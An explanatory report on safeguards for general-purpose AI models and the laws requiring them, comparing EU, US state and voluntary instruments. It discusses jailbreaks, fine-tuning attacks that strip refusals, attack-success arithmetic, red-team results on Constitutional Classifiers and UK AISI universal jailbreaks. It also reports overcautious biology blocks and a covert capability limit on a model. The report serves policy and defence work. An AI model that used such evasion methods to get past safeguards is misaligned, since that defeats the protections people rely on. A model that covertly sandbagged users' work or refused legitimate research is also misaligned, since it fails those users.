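# Keeping safeguards on general-purpose AI effective, and bringing in human control when risks appear

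## What safeguards are and which rules require them

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The same model can tutor a chemistry student and advise a poisoner, so its developer (the company that builds it and puts it on the market, called the "provider" in EU law) adds safeguards, which are measures that make the model less likely to cause harm. Developers began doing this before any law required it. Since 2025, the European Union and several US states have made parts of this practice compulsory, and governments and companies have signed voluntary agreements on the same subject. Under the more demanding of these rules, safeguards must keep working after release, as the model changes and people try to defeat them, and signs of danger must reach someone with the power to act.

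### One harmful request, step by step

A developer's earliest chance to prevent a chatbot from helping someone grow a dangerous virus comes when it chooses the training data, months before the person asks. If the developer removes detailed laboratory protocols from that data, the model can provide less useful information.

The developer may also restrict access by offering its most capable model only to customers it has vetted, in which case this person cannot use it. Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 after the model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of rules for advanced AI.

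If the person does have access, the request may first go through an input filter, a separate program that scores incoming text and can stop it before the model answers. A request that gets through goes to the model, which normally refuses because the developer has trained it to decline requests of this sort (refusal training). If the model complies anyway, an output filter checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off.

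Account monitoring works more slowly and is the step most likely to involve a person. One question about culturing viruses is ordinary for a biology student, but thirty in two weeks, most of them blocked, would be unusual. Monitoring software flags the pattern, and an employee can then read the conversations and close the account.

Much the same list appears in the most detailed of the current rules, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (from here on, the Code). Its Measure 5.1, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives eight examples of what EU drafters call safety mitigations. Half of them correspond to the steps above. The other half are less familiar:

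- tools that other companies can use to reduce the risks of a model;
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about a model's behaviour;
- identification and incident monitoring for AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own;
- newer methods, among them defences against a model that undermines its own safeguards.

The Code's example of data filtering concerns unwanted behavior more than dangerous knowledge. A developer might remove written-out reasoning that misstates how a model reached its answer, so that the new model does not learn to misstate its own reasoning.

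The number of these layers that apply to a request depends on how the developer releases the model. Some developers let anyone download the model's parameters (also called weights), the numbers produced by training. Someone can then ask the virus question on their own computer, where the developer has no filter, account to close or log to read. The only safeguards left are those trained into the model. For this reason, Measure 5.1 ties the choice of safeguards to the developer's "release and distribution strategy".

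### Security against theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters ends up in the same position as someone who downloads them, but without the developer's consent. The Code covers safeguards in Commitment 5 and the security measures meant to prevent such theft in Commitment 6. Commitment 6 includes cybersecurity and the protection of physical infrastructure, and it requires signatories to write down which attackers they intend to keep out, including outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders.

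In the Future of Life Institute copy, the security duty ends once the developer publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them, and it never applies to a model less capable than one already free to download. There is little point in guarding a model that anyone can have. Commitment 5 has no such exemption, because a model can do harm even if nobody has stolen it. Good security also doesn't stop a paying customer from asking the model a harmful question.

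### The instruments

Seven instruments come up repeatedly in this field. The state-law dates and thresholds in the table come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the three statutes. "Operations" are single arithmetic steps, the usual measure of the computing used to train a model.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Since when | Voluntary? |
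|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55, EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵ operations) | 2 August 2025 | No |
| The Code (Safety and Security chapter) | Developers that sign it | Published 10 July 2025 | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 1 January 2026 | No |
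| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | From 1 January 2027 | No |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | As in California | From 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | No |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 20 companies that signed | May 2024 | Yes |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | States and companies that signed | 9 November 2026 | Yes |

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties under Article 55: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Systemic risk is the EU's term for a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Every signatory to the Code must examine four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

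The number of companies that Article 55 covers is less certain than the table suggests. In a statement reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, the independent experts who chaired the drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 developers would be covered. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and urged the European Commission to raise it or find a better test. The American threshold is ten times higher.

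California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and carry out a safety framework, a document on how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, as Kumayama, Levi and colleagues explain in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*. It does not prescribe any particular filter or refusal rate. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

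*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the reasoning. Developers hold most of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, defends mandated transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That seems right, but it means a developer with a modest framework has less to comply with, even though the law fixes the topics the framework must address.

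New York's and Illinois's laws closely follow California's. The law firm Latham & Watkins treats New York's thresholds as materially identical to California's, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York has an extra condition of $100 million in computing costs and a threshold of 100 casualties. This difference probably reflects amendments that New York made after Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. In July 2026, Illinois added a new requirement for an annual audit by an independent third party.

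No comprehensive federal law overrides these statutes, but all three states have prepared for one, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains. State agencies may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of their own. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports, while in Illinois it also applies to the framework and the audit. So far, the federal government has an executive order from June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give it access to models before release. CSIS compared nine state, European and voluntary frameworks and found the same core in all of them: write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and mitigate them. Their scope varies much more, and the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law.

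The Seoul commitments are among the least strict of the nine. The companies that signed them promised to publish safety frameworks, including thresholds for intolerable risk, but no regulator enforces the promise.

### How a voluntary code gains legal weight

Signing the Code is voluntary, but every developer of a model with systemic risk must obey Article 55. The article requires developers to "assess and mitigate" risks, and the Code explains what that means in practice. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. Signatories can therefore use their adherence to the Code to demonstrate compliance. A developer that doesn't sign must comply by other means and persuade the AI Office, the Commission body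 that supervises these developers, that those means are adequate. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty.

CSET describes the benefit more strongly, as a "presumption of conformity" under which regulators would assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. On its page, the Commission says only that signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code. On that wording, a company that signs still has to follow the Code to show compliance. The Code probably also matters to companies that don't sign it. CSET expects it to signal how much depth and rigour regulators will want from a developer that chooses its own measures.

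The Commission lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller firms. The Safety and Security chapter does not apply to companies without a systemic-risk model, so a signature from such a company is little evidence of its safeguards. xAI signed only that chapter and must meet the Act's transparency and copyright duties in another way. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two major Chinese developers, are not on the list.

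Meta has not signed the Code either. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced the refusal in July 2025, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports Meta's two reasons, that the Code creates legal uncertainties for developers and that its measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The second complaint has some merit, since Article 55 lists four brief duties while the Code sets out long and detailed commitments on risk tiers, outside evaluators and reports. But duties that brief need some interpretation before anyone can follow them, and Meta will have to supply its own because it is still bound by the Act.

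### The Paris Call

The newest of the seven instruments came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée Palace on 9 November 2026. The published list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and noted that the text remained open to endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine states, and omitted the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. The wording also varies. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the urgent priorities,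 but the Canadian copy does not.

Signatories promise to include a way to halt any model operations they control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from downloadable models. They also agree to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks force, and notes that it sets no shared risk limits. The text supports this criticism. Signatories pledge to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which adds little where no authority has set any. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Meta or Google, although Google had signed the Code.

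### Three levels of human intervention

Human intervention in this field means a person's decision to block, stop, restrict or withdraw a model or one of its uses. People make these decisions at three levels, and a promise of "human control" is hard to judge without knowing which level it concerns.

At the level of the running model, a person intervenes while the model is working. For example, an employee closes the account of the man who asked the virus questions, or an engineer halts an agent partway through a task. The Paris shutdown promise, which applies mostly at this level, commits developers to having a shutdown switch but lets them decide when to use it.

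At the company level, managers decide about the model as a whole. Measure 4.2 of the Code (Future of Life Institute copy) allows a signatory to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. Where necessary, it must also hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

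A public authority can act on the company, for instance by demanding information, suing, or restricting who may use a model. A 2024 California bill, S.B. 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and CSIS finds no such duty in the later California, New York or Illinois laws. The federal government has used an older tool, export controls, issuing a directive on 12 June 2026 that blocked non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in November Newsom proposed giving California emergency shutdown authority over AI. The proposal, which has not been enacted, would let the state decide on a shutdown, whereas S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry one out.

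## What it means for a safeguard to be robust enough

Shutdown is a last resort for when ordinary safeguards have failed, so it matters how strong those safeguards must be. One sentence in Measure 5.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to the Code to use safeguards that are appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. Adversarial pressure means deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard, and the measure gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. Jailbreaking means wording an input so that the model does what its safeguards should prevent. In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further until the safeguards stop working.

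Commitment 5, which includes this measure, aims to keep the model's systemic risks acceptable, so the natural reading of "sufficiently" is "enough for that purpose". The sentence doesn't define the word by a percentage, a number of hours a safeguard must hold out, or a kind of attacker it must resist. The strength required therefore depends on what the model could do without safeguards. A model that can't help anyone build a weapon needs hardly any protection against that misuse, even if its refusals are easy to defeat, but one that could guide a trained chemist through the work needs a great deal.

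The Code's glossary defines "including" as introducing the minimum a term requires, so a safeguard must be robust to be appropriate. The eight safeguards listed under the measure are examples, and a signatory may leave out any of them if it can keep the risks acceptable without it.

### The eight examples under attack

Filtering the training data and training the model to refuse both work through the model's parameters, so these safeguards come with every copy of the model. Refusals can be bypassed with clever wording or removed by further training. Clever wording is less effective against data filtering, because the model never learned the filtered material, but someone who has the removed documents can train the model on them.

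Input and output filters stay on the developer's servers, so outsiders can try to get past them but can't retrain them, and the developer can replace one that fails. Staged access limits who can try to get past the filters, since the developer admits vetted users first and lets in more people as monitoring results arrive. The Code's version of staging includes not offering the parameters for download "initially", but once the developer does offer them, that step can't be undone.

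Tools that help other companies reduce risks work only if those companies use them. The measures for AI agents, such as model identification and incident monitoring, mostly help people trace what an agent has done. Quantitative guarantees would best establish whether a safeguard is sufficient, because a developer could point to a proven limit on failure, but such proofs seem far off for the most capable models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes full resistance to jailbreaks as probably impossible for any model.

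The last example, emerging methods, includes defences against a model that subverts its own safeguards. Jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, by contrast, come from people. The Code probably covers both kinds of threat, since loss of control is one of the four risks that every signatory must examine.

### Why the standard rises

Three definitions in the Code's glossary make Measure 5.1 more demanding over time. "Appropriate" means suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. "Best practice" means the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as best "at any given point in time". "State of the art" means the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice. In the Code's first recital, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often require at least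 the state of the art, unless something less advanced can conclusively rule out the risk.

The duty can therefore grow without any change to the text. Suppose most developers today check messages one at a time, and in two years most of them also look for patterns across a user's whole history. A developer that had changed nothing would then fall below best practice.

One weakness of this arrangement is that the regulated companies decide among themselves what best practice is. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published such policies. If all twelve neglected a safeguard, best practice would not include it. The state of the art partly corrects for this because it includes research that no company has yet adopted. Outsiders can also check what companies say they do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*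 (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the Code's third draft, measure by measure, with leading companies' public documents.

Measure 5.1 is less concrete than AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) suggests. The guest commentary credits the Code with turning the Act's high-level requirements into concrete standards.

California's SB 53 requires less, since it holds a developer to its own safety framework and sets no level of robustness. A company that promised a modest filter and ran it would meet that requirement, whereas a signatory to the Code with the same filter would have to explain to the AI Office how it satisfies Measure 5.1. One advantage of California's approach is that outsiders can more easily check whether a company followed its framework than whether its safeguards are sufficient.

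### Reliability, average failure rates and determined attackers

A safeguard is reliable if it works in ordinary use, for example by blocking plainly worded requests for help with a dangerous virus while allowing biology homework questions. It is robust if it keeps working when someone tries to defeat it. The Code's appendix on sources of risk lists failures of the two separately, as "lack of performance reliability" and "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails".

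When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it reported tests of reliability and robustness separately. In one set of hacking tests, the company's filters stopped the model from making any progress, but Anthropic noted that nobody was trying to evade them. That result is good evidence of reliability but little evidence of robustness, which the company tested with deliberate attacks.

A low average failure rate can mislead because people can try repeatedly. Suppose a filter misses 1 harmful request in 200, so a single attempt has a 0.5% chance of succeeding. If someone makes 200 independent attempts, the chance that the filter blocks them all is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

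Now suppose the developer closes the account after five blocked attempts. The attacker has to succeed within five tries, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.995⁵, or 2.5%. The attacker's chances have fallen by a factor of about 25 with no change to the filter, so testing the filter alone would not measure this improvement.

Real attackers don't keep to these assumptions. Someone who opens forty accounts and makes five attempts on each is back to 200 attempts and a 63% chance of success, so the five-attempt limit helps only to the extent that accounts are hard to open. Attackers also learn from each refusal. If practice raises their success rate from 0.5% to 5% per attempt, they have a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

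Attempts to bypass a safeguard are also not independent. A filter with an average failure rate of 0.5% may block some wordings every time but always miss others, so anyone who learns a wording it misses would succeed on the first try. The worst case is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests.

Some changes to the example help the defender. If a plan needs three forbidden answers instead of one, 200 independent attempts produce at least three only about 8% of the time.

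Closing accounts after repeated blocks can shut out ordinary customers. Anthropic reported at launch that under 5% of Fable 5 sessions set off its filters. If the rate were 5% for every user, a rule that closes accounts after five blocks would shut out an ordinary customer after about a hundred sessions. A developer with a broad filter needs a person to review flagged accounts, or a milder response than closing them.

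### How access changed what was enough for Mythos and Fable

In 2026, Anthropic applied different standards to models of similar ability. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in April the company gave Mythos Preview to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to the system card, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic withheld it from everyone else because of the large increase in its capabilities.

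Anthropic could rely heavily on vetting when its users were about fifty known organisations. A public release would need safeguards that could withstand anonymous users, and the company planned to first test new ones on a less dangerous model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had made wider access conditional on building sufficient safeguards.

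By 9 June, Anthropic judged its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It launched one new model in two configurations, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says have the same parameters. Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to vetted partners. Fable 5 went to the public with filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a filter flags a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. This makes a false alarm less disruptive than an outright refusal, so the developer can use a broader filter.

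Safeguards could be "robust enough" while still being breakable. The system card describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Anthropic said it aimed to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that it could detect and stop the attacker before the jailbreak was used on a large scale. It also began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. This addresses a weakness in the five-attempt rule, which an attacker can exploit by dividing the work into pieces that each look harmless.

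The US government disagreed within three days. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recounts that officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had got past Fable 5's safeguards. When Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access, the Commerce Department issued the export-control directive of 12 June. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

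Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the finding was narrow and exposed no capability that other public models lacked. It adds that the government's standard, applied to every company, would essentially halt new releases. The company's later tests supported the claim about other models, since several less capable ones identified the same vulnerabilities. This comparison is a good reason to treat one bypass as minor, but it would be a weak general rule because every developer could point to the others and none would have to improve.

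Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. In October Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for verified security professionals, with fewer blocks on their work. Anthropic's standard for a sufficient safeguard now depends on who the user is.

### Three hard cases

Once anyone can download a model's parameters, only the safeguards trained into the model remain. An attacker can make a thousand attempts in private, and if each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. The attacker can also retrain the model, which Measure 5.1 explicitly counts as adversarial pressure. Withdrawal and recall, the Code's remedies for unacceptable risk, don't affect copies that people already have.

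For such a model, the developer should ask whether the risks would be acceptable without the refusals. Part of the answer is in the Model Report, where a signatory to the Code justifies to the AI Office that a model's risks are acceptable. The report must compare the risks with safeguards in place to the risks with the model's full abilities drawn out. If the latter are unacceptable, it's hard to see how trained-in refusals could make the release safe enough. Filtering the training data might, if the missing knowledge is hard enough to restore. The Code does not prohibit publishing parameters, but Measure 5.1 makes doing so much harder to justify for a dangerous model.

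A safeguard that stops novices but not experts might be enough for a model that has nothing to teach an expert. Anthropic long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but at the Fable launch it said it was no longer certain that this was enough. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the new model falls short of the threshold for helping to create novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

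The Code's definition of weapons risk includes both lowering the barriers for novices and increasing the damage that capable actors can do. A safeguard that stops only novices does not address the second risk.

"Expert" can also mean someone skilled in the dangerous subject or someone skilled in manipulating a language model, a distinction Anthropic makes in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks. A person may have only one of these skills. But if a skilled jailbreaker publishes a technique that is easy to repeat, a biologist who can't jailbreak can use it, and so can a novice, so a safeguard that stops novices today may not stop them next month.

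Safeguards can block legitimate research. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months. An update in August cut biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, which mostly helped people asking health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, so professional biologists still couldn't use Fable 5 for their research.

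A filter that sees only the request can't always tell legitimate research from an attack. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Vetting the researcher adds information that the request doesn't contain, and is probably a better solution than continually adjusting the filter.

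Measure 5.1 sets no limit on false alarms, but "appropriate" means necessary as well as suitable, and another recital encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. A signatory that blocked an entire field of science for years would struggle to show that the block was necessary.

Users can at least work around a block they know about, but Fable 5 initially had a hidden limit on its usefulness for AI research. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic withdrew the limit after researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". The revised safeguard sends AI research requests to an Opus model.

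### Who decides what is sufficient

An obvious objection to Measure 5.1 is that the word "sufficiently" lets the company that has to meet the standard set it. The developer chooses its criteria for acceptable risk, runs many of the tests and writes the justification. Outside testers already find that developers prefer to make such judgements themselves. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that companies listen to FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many leading developers, but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act.

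Defenders of the wording can reply that a fixed number would soon be out of date. A rule that filters must stop 99% of attacks would need a list of attacks to test against, and developers would tune their filters to that list. Fable 5's new filter passes such a test for one known technique, but that is little evidence that it would stop the next one.

How dangerous an answer is also depends on the tools people already have. Anthropic's draft scale uses Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software, as an example. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have caused a serious incident. Every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same output would score zero.

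The developer's discretion has some limits. Its Model Report must describe each safeguard, how it meets Measure 5.1 and where it falls short. If the developer relies on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, it must be able to justify that choice to the AI Office on request. The more its decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard under attack.

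The case against a fixed blocking rate is convincing, but a rate isn't the only thing the drafters could have fixed.

The Code requires signatories to plan for theft of a model's parameters by roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. For misuse, the nearest equivalent is a requirement that testers match the skills of the attackers in risk scenarios that the developer writes. A similarly specific description of the attacker for misuse would give developers and regulators a common test and stay useful longer than a percentage.

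After the June dispute, Anthropic began drafting its severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale grades jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how much they add to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks they work on, and how easily they can be found and turned into an attack. CNAS proposes similar criteria, but would have two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, reproduce each reported jailbreak and assess its severity. Developers would then no longer be the main judges of whether their own safeguards had failed seriously.

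## Why safeguards lose their effect after release

A safeguard can pass its tests before release and still fail a few months later. Attackers may find better methods, or someone may retrain the model. The model may get tools or computing time that the tests didn't cover. A way of monitoring that worked on an older model may also reveal less about a newer, more capable one. Researchers have measured attacks and retraining in some detail, but there is less evidence on tools and monitoring, and it is more indirect.

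### Attackers improve

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its testers pose as attackers and time themselves. They found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The forbidden answers they obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

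The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the older model and more than 7 hours on the newer one, about 40 times as long. This is evidence that defenders are improving. However, the attack used on the older model was already public, while the newer model required a new one. The 7 hours is therefore the time the first attacker needs, and anyone who copies the method after it is published may need only minutes.

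The comparison covers only two models and one kind of harm. It also measures whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answer. UK AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

In spring 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute's researchers developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Experts took about a working day to get past the safeguards for both hacking (six hours) and biology (seven hours), though the two times aren't directly comparable.

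Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of how hard safeguards are to break. In February 2026, UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A program can keep running attacks overnight, so the difficulty of an attack depends more on computing power and on how quickly the developer notices.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 to 2026

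Anthropic has published unusually full results for two generations of one safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers. It trains these filters on examples that a language model generates from written rules about permitted and forbidden content (the "constitution"). *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the original version, which paired an input filter with an output filter.

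Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten of its questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a low estimate of more than 3,000. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. One had seemed to succeed because a software error kept delivering text briefly after the filter had flagged it.

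The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product. A revised version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute, but no human testers attacked it. In automated tests with a new set of chemical-weapons questions, it blocked over 95% of attacks, while the model's own refusals blocked 14%. The paper's abstract reports the 0.38% figure for the revised version close to the 3,000 hours of human testing, which were spent on the prototype.

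A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on the two-filter design. Testers found 13 high-risk breaches, meaning attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Attackers had probably improved, but some of the breaches may reflect looser settings, because the retested version used smaller filters and refused far fewer ordinary requests than the prototype.

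The old design checked questions and answers separately, which was a structural weakness. Its successor uses one filter to check both together. Running that filter on everything would take a lot of compute, so a probe (a simple calculation on the model's internal activity) screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the filter.

| Version | Testing | Breaches | Computing cost | Ordinary requests refused |
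|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, January 2025 | Over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak | – | About 44% |
| Revised version, January 2025 | Automated only | Under 5% of attacks succeeded | 23.7% added to the model's cost | 0.38 points more than without filters |
| Two-filter design, retested by Cunningham and colleagues | 695,000 queries | 13 high-risk, 4 of them universal | About 29 times the successor's | 0.073% |
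| Successor, January 2026 | 1,736 hours, 198,000 attempts | 1 high-risk, none universal | About 1% added to the model's cost | 0.05% |

The successor uses much less computing than its predecessor. Anthropic says it adds only roughly 1%, so a developer has little financial reason to leave the filter off. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Most of that drop came before the new design, since the two-filter version already had a refusal rate of only 0.073% when retested.

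The gain in robustness is less certain. The successor had one high-risk breach in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, against 0.019 per thousand for the older design. If the successor were no more robust than the older design, testers would have expected about 3.7 breaches, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats attempts as independent, which is not quite true. The successor is probably stronger, but the test was too small to be confident by how much.

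Testers in the paid programme also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts outside the programme then found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the 2025 system, Anthropic now reports one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, while the original paper reports none. The later count may include another round of testing.

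Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, using two of the attacks that had worked on the older filters. Its score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. An attacker may therefore get much worse answers than the unprotected model would give. The difference between the two attacks suggests, though, that a better attack would reduce the model's performance less.

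### Someone retrains the model

Cheap, basic techniques are enough to remove the refusals from a downloadable model, according to UK AISI. Some developers also let customers retrain hosted models, and the institute warns that this more permissive access may introduce further weaknesses.

Safeguards probably lose their effect because refusal training leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that further training rarely changes a model's underlying abilities. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" that hides them, and a little more training on a relevant task makes them usable again. If that is right, a company that retrains a model on its own harmless documents might damage the wrapper by accident. The retraining experiments in *Deep Ignorance* used text about biological threats, so they don't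 show how often that happens.

Developers have tried to make refusals harder to train away, without much success. O'Brien and colleagues cite about ten studies in which researchers undid such defences within several hundred training steps (updates to the model's parameters). O'Brien's team filtered the training data instead.

The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list of biology keywords, which removed about 8% of the main training data. In the last phase of training, a milder version used a second program to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

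The researchers measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The filtered models did badly on it, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same experiments, makes a slightly weaker claim, reporting that the filter also removed a good deal of harmless text and that the models kept "most of" their performance.

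O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the filtered models on text about biological threats. The protection withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the other defences they compared. That is about 30,000 scientific papers, assuming 10,000 tokens each, and would be a serious obstacle for an amateur. But it is only about 0.05% of the text originally used to train the models, so a well-funded attacker could retrain them on much more.

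A filtered model could still use the missing knowledge when the researchers included it in the model's input, as a search tool might. Adding circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But every defence they tried failed when attackers combined retraining with supplied information.

The models were small, and the researchers trained them only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on the public version of WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. The experiment can't rule out that a much more capable model could reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from the rest of biology.

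Results from specialised biology models are less encouraging. In October 2026, UK AISI found that filtering worked well in downloadable protein models but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that retraining can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that some of this knowledge may be present in the model even before retraining. These models work on biological data such as protein and virus sequences, so the results don't contradict the experiments on language models. But they suggest that a developer should test how durable its own filtering is before relying on the result from *Deep Ignorance*.

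### The model gets new tools or more computing time

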